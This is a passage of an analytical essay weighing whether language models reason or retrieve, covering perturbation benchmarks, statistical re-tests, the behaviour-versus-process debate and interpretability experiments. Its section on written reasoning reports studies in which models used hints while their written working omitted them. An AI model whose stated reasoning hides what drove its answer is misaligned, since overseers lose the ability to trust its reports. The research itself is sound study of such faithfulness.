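These predictions are rather loose. If a model relies on approximate retrieval, it should fail on unfamiliar problems, but outsiders seldom know which problems are unfamiliar to it. If it reasons, its accuracy should stay stable, but only when the altered problem is no harder than the original. Each hypothesis therefore needs a stated result that would falsify it, such as a drop in accuracy of a specified size.

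### Arithmetic in another base

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models could already do and changed a rule in each. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, with 1,000 sums in each base.

A model could fail such a test because it missed the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked what number comes after a given one, an easy question whose answer can depend on the base. GPT-4 got at least 90% of these questions right in every base, so it was mostly following the instruction. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the sums themselves when the prompt told it to work step by step.

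| Base | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 24.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 14.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 8.9 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 9.1 | 88.7 |

The first column of results gives the best evidence for retrieval. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which they almost never use, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Difficulty doesn't explain this well, since base 16 needs six digits beyond 0 to 9. Similarly, when the testers redefined the compass directions, GPT-4's accuracy at locating objects fell from 98% to 71% if they swapped north and south, and to 9% if they turned the whole map upside down. The north–south swap may have been more familiar because some plotting software flips the vertical axis.

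The last column is evidence that GPT-4 wasn't only retrieving memorized answers. Sixteen worked examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, though they can't contain the answers to 1,000 different sums. GPT-4 presumably picked up a procedure from the examples and applied it to new numbers. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which fits the results in both columns.

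The size of the drop varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at drawing logical conclusions fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped places. Guessing would have scored 50% on the chess task. All four models date from early 2023 or before, so these figures may not describe current models.

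### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the other three alterations to school mathematics problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each, or 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models on them. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

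The table shows four of the models, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that current LLMs copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning.

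The drop for new names and numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a sample of only 100 original questions. If a model would get 85% of all such questions right, its score on 100 of them has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6 questions, so a gap of four points could easily be luck. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a tutorial on statistical testing by Desi Ivanova and two co-authors, uses the study as its case study. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the tutorial's assumptions.

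A retest largely supports the statisticians. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) gave the questions to 20 of the same models and used an analysis that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for this removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases. With different prompt formats, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop.

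A non-significant result undermines the general claim about LLMs, but it doesn't show that a model is unaffected, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. The retest found different weaknesses in different models, such as trouble with arithmetic or with keeping track of which number belonged to which object.

The drops in accuracy from adding irrelevant clauses are much too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

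This is less clearly a failure of reasoning. A reader might well assume that the question mentions the small kiwis because somebody wants to leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with irrelevant clauses weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

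The post concludes that the 2024 finding no longer describes the best models. But GPT-4o, which was in the original study, also showed no clear drop on the 117 questions. If the filtering was sound, ambiguous wording accounted for part of the original result, and newer models don't fully explain the difference between the two results.

The filtering may have been too strict, however. Two models audited the clauses and agreed poorly, one keeping 12% and the other 36%. Keeping only the clauses that a model labels irrelevant may also select those that models can easily ignore. One of the rejected clauses was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which wouldn't confuse most people if the question asked for today's price.

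Ambiguity can't explain at least one of the original errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave o1-preview a shopping list with current prices and asked what the shopper should pay now, adding that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct total was $291, but the model took off 10% and answered $261.90.

So the drop persists on the newer models for clauses that a sensible reader might act on, but it seems to disappear for the few that passed the audit. A rerun in which people judged the clauses would be more convincing.

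### How slips add up

A system that reasons but makes occasional mistakes will do worse on longer problems, so a drop in accuracy on them does not by itself separate the two hypotheses. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and mistakes go uncorrected, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Steps | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% |
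| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% |
| 1,023 | 0.003% | 35.9% |

A careful clerk who makes one mistake in every hundred steps would almost never finish a calculation of 1,023 steps correctly, but we wouldn't conclude that the clerk can't reason. To check whether similar slips explain a model's failures on long problems, a tester can estimate the model's error rate per step from short problems and use it to predict accuracy on long ones. If the model does much worse than predicted, that could count against slips as the explanation.

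GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer. This is poor evidence of memorization, though Wu and colleagues took it as a sign of it, because any system with a higher *p* loses fewer percentage points. Going from two digits to four roughly doubles the steps, so accuracy should be roughly squared if the rate of slips is constant. In base 9 that gives 0.386², or 14.9%, and GPT-4 scored 14.6%. In base 10 it gives 96.4%, but GPT-4 scored only 83.4%, so accuracy there fell faster than constant slips would predict. In base 16 it gives 54.8%, but GPT-4 scored 9.1%, a drop that constant slips can't explain.

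The effect of adding clauses to GSM-Symbolic problems is harder to interpret. Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1% with no extra clause, 68.1% with one and 41.8% with two. If each clause had lowered the score by the same proportion, the score with two would have been about 59%. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard the accelerating decline as consistent with their view that models don't reason formally.

But one clause can add several steps, as the paper's example shows. A 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so finding the total takes four arithmetic operations. Adding a clause that lowers the price again after 25 minutes raises the number to seven. A second added clause offers a discount on bills over $10, which requires a comparison and a percentage calculation. The decline also wasn't universal, since o1-preview scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on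 the same three sets.

### Puzzles of increasing length

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested length more directly. They studied reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

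- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too.
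- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and had to list every move for a simulator to check. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which was around seven to nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

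Much of the criticism appeared in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves those puzzles out. Even so, most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

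The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen first assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up the available output at six or seven disks, but dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong. At about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both within the limit of 64,000. The revised paper excludes puzzles with more than twelve disks, and the collapse happens well before that point.

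Lawsen then argued that the models stop early on purpose, quoting one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first failure came after about 40 of the 255 moves. If a model had only abbreviated a correct solution, every move it wrote would be valid. Deciding between the explanations would require counting how many attempts contain an illegal move and how many only break off.

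Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy but acknowledges running too few trials for a firm conclusion. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model relying on approximate retrieval should also succeed. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they didn't allow the models to use code.

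The two sides partly disagree about what the test should measure. Someone who knows the method but makes a mistake in move 40 has, in one sense, reasoned about the puzzle, despite failing to carry out the reasoning. If the models already knew the method but made mistakes in carrying it out, that would also explain why supplying it didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues answered that Checker Jumping, whose method is less familiar, gave the same result.

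Slips can account for some of the apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed all 25 attempts with nine disks. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so a score of 18.2% corresponds to a probability of *p* ≈ 0.993 of getting each move right. With the same *p*, the model would solve the nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, about 3% of the time and would have roughly a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts. The drop from eight disks to nine can therefore be explained without a sudden loss of ability.

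Other results don't fit the calculation well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If it made errors at a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same point on average in both cases. The same model was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks but failed the 11-move River Crossing. *p* would have to be under 0.77 to produce a score below 5% over 11 moves.

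Shojaee and colleagues offer a retrieval explanation, suggesting that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. A simpler explanation is that the next move is harder to find in River Crossing. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. River Crossing requires some search, so a model could reason equally well about both puzzles and still do worse on River Crossing. Changing the number base is a better test because it varies familiarity while changing the difficulty much less.

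Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But this setting removes only the randomness, and the most probable token can still be wrong. In Blocks World, the same change moved the collapse from 30 blocks to 4. A limit that moves that far with one setting is a poor guide to what a model can do. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so a claim about present systems would need a new run.

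### Human results on altered problems

Most of these studies compare models with an ideal reasoner. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood mathematics wouldn't show such variation when only the names change, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Wu and colleagues hypothesized that people could cope with unfamiliar rules if they had enough time, but didn't test this.

Mitchell describes a study in which she and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?", where the usual answer is *pqrt*. They then supplied an altered alphabet, with either some letters reordered or symbols in place of letters, and posed puzzles that used it. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Variations on number puzzles and story analogies mostly gave the same pattern.

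The human results make it hard to argue that the altered puzzles were simply more difficult. The other experiments lack this kind of evidence. However, the models tested were GPT-3 and some of its successors, so the comparison establishes a difference only between people and those models.

Human scores can also help detect contamination. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, which suggests that the newer one was easier, although different students sat the two. Models did worse on the 2025 edition, possibly because the 2024 problems were in their training data.

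Testing people could also settle the dispute about irrelevant clauses. If many adults also answered 185 to the kiwi problem, the wording would be at fault, but if hardly any did, the models' answer would look like a real mistake. A fair human baseline for the Tower of Hanoi would have people write out all 255 moves for eight disks on paper, without disks to look at.

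## Whether behaviour is enough or the process must be examined

Researchers use perturbation tests to infer how a model works from the problems it fails. They disagree about whether such evidence could ever show that a system is intelligent. Some think behaviour is enough, because we judge other people by their behaviour. Others reply that very different processes can give the same answers, so testers have to examine the process too.

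### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. It asked whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answered yes. Going by the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the argument has four premises:

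1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can.
2. We decide whether other people have it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current LLMs do at least as well as people whom we credit with general intelligence.

According to an article by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the claim about current LLMs into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires achievements such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the best models have reached the lower two tiers. In a Turing test that UC San Diego researchers reported in March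 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human.

It is hard to tell what would make Chen and colleagues withdraw their conclusion. They hold that no single test is definitive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They also have a reply to each of the usual complaints. For example, they compare LLMs making things up to people having false memories, and they answer the complaint that LLMs have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Most of these replies are reasonable individually, but together they leave few failures that could count against the conclusion. Daniel Story, a reader who commented on Daily Nous, also noticed that their definition uses human abilities as its standard, while they dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred.

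In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the definition. He thinks it is circular if "cognitive tasks" are just the tasks that need intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, since a good imitation would satisfy it, much as pyrite would count as gold if gold meant any yellow metal. Feser takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics or science normally follows from that capacity but is distinct from it.

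Feser then argues that computers only simulate intelligence, however well they perform, because that is all their designs can do. He compares them to stage magicians, who keep improving their tricks without getting closer to real magic because their methods are sleight of hand and illusion. A program, he argues, responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He calls this a conceptual point and denies that it competes with other explanations of the evidence.

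A reader of Feser's blog asked whether any behaviour requires intelligence and so will always be beyond computers. Another reader replied that the point was about understanding, not behaviour. If so, no behavioural test could count against the claim that computers lack understanding. Yet Feser himself cites behaviour when he writes that programs' lack of understanding shows when someone trips them up. He adds that fixing the fault only makes the simulation more convincing, but then it's hard to see why the fault was evidence of anything about understanding in the first place.

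The comparison with magic also assumes that we know how the trick works. Engineers know how they trained LLMs, but much less about the methods the models learned. As Bergen said in Johnson's article, "we do not understand why we were successful".

### Whether machines should face a different test

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a more persuasive objection in the comments on Daily Nous. When a person answers a question well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and often that the person had no phone to hand. Maudlin compares this to seeing something in a grocery store and judging that it grew on a plant. A glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. On his view, treating machines differently isn't a bias, because it only means using all the evidence.

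Suppose, for illustration, that a system that reasons gets 95% of familiar problems right and a system that retrieves gets 90%. Ten right answers in a row are then only (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7, times as likely from the system that reasons. If the problems are altered and the reasoning system still gets 95% right but the retrieving system gets only 40%, the ratio is (0.95/0.40)¹⁰, or about 5,700.

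If a person has never seen a set of problems, we can usually rule out that they are recalling the answers, so we can test them on the original versions. A model trained on much of the web may have seen those problems, so it needs to be tested on altered versions. Chen and colleagues can still hold that evidence should count in the same way for people and machines, but it doesn't follow that the same test is enough for both.

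In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the statistical optimisation of token prediction already sufficiently explains what LLMs do, and that it doesn't involve intelligence. On Vannacci's view, establishing AGI would require evidence that this known mechanism cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

No computer could meet this condition, because everything a computer does follows from its program, its data and its inputs. The condition would also count against people if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. "Token prediction" describes an LLM's output better than it describes the process that produces that output. For example, a system could predict what comes after "3,412 × 5,678 =" by looking up the product or by calculating it.

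### The giant lookup table

Maudlin also used a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981. In it, a machine contains only an enormous table that pairs every possible input with a suitable reply. To hold a conversation, the machine looks up everything both sides have said so far. It would answer like an intelligent person, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

In principle such a table can pass any behavioural test of limited length, including one with altered problems, because its makers could list every possible question beforehand. It could pass some tests in practice too. The imaginary Model M in the first section had to multiply four-digit numbers, and a table of all the products would score 1,000 out of 1,000 without multiplying anything. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and each product has at most eight digits, so at one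 byte per digit the table would take about 650 megabytes, which would fit on a phone.

A lookup table covering every pair of *n*-digit numbers needs 81 × 10²ⁿ⁻² entries, or about 8 × 10³⁹ for twenty digits. A machine with room for a trillion entries could hold roughly one in 10²⁸ of them. If testers draw random pairs of twenty-digit numbers after the makers have finished the machine, and it gets most of them right, it cannot be looking up the answers. To conclude this, the testers must know roughly how much the machine can store and that nobody outside is helping it.

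A table for conversation is even less practical. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter because the argument is conceptual. He is right about the definition of intelligence, because if a table could in principle do all the tasks, intelligence isn't the ability to do them. But Chen and colleagues also claim that doing the tasks is evidence of intelligence, and a machine that nobody could build does little to weaken that claim. Maudlin adds that LLMs are proof that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent.

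### Behaviour as evidence about process

A system that doesn't look up its answers in a table may still be using shortcuts, approximate retrieval or a mixture of these with reasoning. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues formally that a tester who sees only an output can't tell which of several possible mechanisms produced it. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks cannot solve this problem, and that AI research should infer internal processes, as psychology began to do in the late 1950s when it stopped treating behaviour as sufficient.

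The formal argument proves less than this. Every further answer shrinks the set of possible mechanisms, because the true mechanism must be able to produce all the outputs so far. The perturbation tests that Konigsberg counts as evidence about process also consist only of questions and answers.

Konigsberg's best example from psychology is also behavioural. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object in different orientations. The time people took to answer rose in a straight line with the angle between the two orientations, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Checking only whether the answers were correct would not have revealed this pattern. One would expect it if people rotate a mental image, but there is no obvious reason for it if they compare lists of features.

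Behaviour can be good evidence about process when the possible processes would produce different behaviour. Konigsberg asks people who claim that an AI system reasons or is becoming more general to state which failure on an altered problem, failure of transfer or finding about the mechanism would count against their claim.

A model that has memorised answers will usually get a problem wrong if the content is familiar but the structure is new, because the memorised answer belongs to the old structure. GPT-4's trouble with sums in base 9 is an example. This casts doubt on a prediction by Konigsberg, who suggests comparing such problems with ones that have a familiar structure and new content, and expects a memoriser to do better when the content is familiar.

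### Deriving a test from a theory

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) gives a procedure for working out such predictions. The tester specifies the capability, identifies the theory of what it involves, and derives what it would require of a system and its surroundings. The tester then checks the proposed benchmark, which fails if a system can pass it without the required mechanism.

Kalaitzidis applies this to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The three researchers would compare how many trials a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and count how many hours of exposure the machine needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure only the result.

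In cybernetics, one of the traditions behind the proposal, learning means correcting errors through feedback from the environment. Researchers could test for this kind of learning by disrupting the feedback. A machine that learns from feedback should then adapt less well, while one that relies on earlier training should perform much as before.

Kalaitzidis also says people should reject the approach if its tests fail to separate the two kinds of system, or if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions at least as well. Few critics of benchmarks say so clearly what would refute their approach. However, the paper doesn't run the comparison, and it describes what the procedure produces as candidates that still need validation.

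The procedure also depends on having the right theory. A machine could reason in a way that no current theory describes, and it would then fail a test designed to detect a different mechanism. Kalaitzidis treats disagreement over what a theory requires as a finding rather than a defect, which may make it easier to excuse the procedure's failures.

Kalaitzidis's condition for refutation is about predicting behaviour, so a test of the mechanism is worth running only if it improves our predictions of what the system will do elsewhere. Chen and colleagues could accept that reason for examining the process, and so could the designers of frameworks that measure only behaviour, such as Google DeepMind's. Feser's argument doesn't provide that reason, because he would deny that a machine is intelligent whatever it went on to do.

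### Stated rules

The easiest way to examine the process is to ask the system how it got its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles use simple concepts such as "inside" or "above".

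Beger and colleagues had the models state the rule as well as produce the grid, then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, and o3 stated that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it didn't refer to the middle of the row.

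With its medium reasoning setting, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right when it received them as numbers, while people who saw pictures got 73.0% right. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that when the models' grids were correct, they had stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. If the 70% figure, which covers all three models, holds for o3, then o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule for about 54% of the puzzles, and people did so for about 66%, which would put people ahead.

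Accuracy could also make the models look worse than they were. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or to 29.2% when it could run Python code. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models gave for the pictures captured the intended concept. The models often had trouble with other things, such as working out the grid's size.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. Sorting values by frequency is a fairly natural idea for a solver that sees only a list of numbers, and the human participants never saw the numbers. The models often failed to find the human concept, which matters more for a claim about humanlike abstraction than for one about reasoning in general.

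The stated rule may also differ from what the model did. The model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but a model could find the grid by some other method and then make up a rule to fit it. A better check would be to test the model on a new grid where the stated rule and the intended rule give different answers.

### Written reasoning

The working that reasoning models write out may not reflect what produced their answers, though it seems to offer a more direct view of the process than the answers alone. Konigsberg describes two experiments that tested this. Turpin and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut the working short or put mistakes into it, and the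 final answer often hardly changed.

Those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested newer reasoning models with hints. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

These results show that written working can leave out something that affected the answer, but not that the working had no effect. If a model still answers correctly after a mistake is put into its working, it may have noticed the mistake, or the problem may have been easy enough to solve without working. To separate these explanations, a tester could first check which problems the model can solve without working, and then put mistakes only into the working for the others.

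### Evidence from inside the model

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal activity as well as their answers. The study generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, which reduces the risk of contamination, and gave each puzzle ten test grids. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. But every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

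The models probably had reliable rules for some puzzles and partial or unreliable ones for others, so the 24% figure isn't evidence that they were guessing. If every grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, a model would solve all ten on only about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰). If it either had the rule and always applied it correctly or didn't have it at all, it would solve all ten on about 63% of puzzles. The actual figure, just under 24%, lies between these. Some failures may also be slips, because a single wrong square makes a whole grid wrong.

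Mondorf and colleagues then examined how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had similar representations even when their rules and layouts were very different. The representations grouped much less by concepts such as "inside and outside". This is some evidence against the idea that the models treat every puzzle as an unrelated pattern. But it doesn't show that the models use these groupings to find the answer, because a representation can contain information that has no effect on the output.

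To show that a model uses an internal representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found internal activity associated with Texas that seemed to connect Dallas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced this with activity associated with California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

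The experiment supports the claim that this model sometimes works in two steps, but it doesn't measure how often. Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the successful examples may not be typical.

### Process claims that a test could refute

Suppose someone claims that Model M works out (17 + 25) × 3 by finding 42 and then tripling it. Testers could look for the internal activity that represents 42, replace it with the activity that represents 50 in other problems, and let the model finish. If the claim is true, the answer should change from 126 to 150. Another wrong answer, such as 131, would not support the claim, since damage to almost any part of a model could spoil its arithmetic. As a control, testers should also replace unrelated activity, which should leave the answer at 126.

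The table gives this claim with three others that fit the same pattern.

| Process claim | What testers change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses an intermediate sum | The internal activity for 42 becomes that for 50 | The answer is seldom 150, or the control changes it just as often |
| The model relies on its written working | "42" becomes "50" in the working, on problems it can't solve without working | The answer stays 126 and the model doesn't point out the mistake |
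| The model follows the rule it states | A new grid, for which the stated rule and its rivals give different results | The output fits a rival rule |
| The model learns from feedback | The feedback stops or becomes random | It improves just as quickly as before |

Each claim also needs numerical thresholds for failure. For the intermediate sum, the claimant might choose 200 new problems and agree to give up the claim if fewer than 160 answers change as predicted, or if the control changes more than ten answers. The testers should decide where to intervene using separate problems. Otherwise they could search through the model until some change happened to produce the predicted answers on those 200.

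A hypothesis can be true even when a prediction based on it fails, as the Duhem problem implies. The testers may have changed the wrong part of the model, or the model may have a second route to the answer. Testers can check these explanations. For instance, if there is a second route, blocking both routes should stop the model from reaching 126.

These tests also need different kinds of access. Anyone who can use a model can check whether it follows its stated rule. Changing its written reasoning requires some control over the text it reads as its own, and changing its internal activity requires access to its internals. Mondorf and colleagues used only models whose weights are public, partly so that others could repeat their results. For most leading commercial models, only the developer or someone it gives access to can run the internal test.

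## Generality as breadth and as efficiency of learning

Claims about generality concern the range of things a model can do, so even a complete explanation of how it multiplies is not enough to test them. People use "generality" in two senses. Generality as breadth means succeeding at many kinds of task, and generality as efficiency of learning means needing little experience to master something new. The claim that AI is becoming more general can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

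### Universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition of breadth comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned this into a formula:

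Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that picks each action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total reward capped at 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
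- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so success in the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much. An agent that does well only at chess scores almost zero, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

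Nobody can calculate an agent's score, partly because the sum has infinitely many terms, but mainly because no program can compute *K* in general. Suppose one could. A short program could then use it to search for the first object with a complexity above a million bits, and print that object. But that short program would itself be a description of the object far below a million bits long, which contradicts the object's complexity being above a million bits. We can find a short program for an environment, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

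The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can give even a poor agent a score close to the maximum.

Testers can still sample environments. The AGI Society lists one attempt, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which automatically generates interactive environments and measures how well an agent adapts to them. Testers can refute a claim about an agent's score on such a sample, but not a claim about Υ itself.

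### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, is less ambitious and easier to apply. It rates a system's depth (how well it performs compared with people) separately from its breadth. The table lists its levels above "no AI", with some of the paper's 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
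|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

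To count as "Competent AGI", a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks, and whether a system qualifies can depend on which ones are included. A system that reaches the required level on 51 of 100 tasks qualifies, but if someone adds two tasks that it fails, it reaches that level on exactly half and no longer qualifies.

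The grid also has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. A system could double the number of tasks it can do and stay in the same column, so the grid is poorly suited to testing claims that AI is *becoming* more general.

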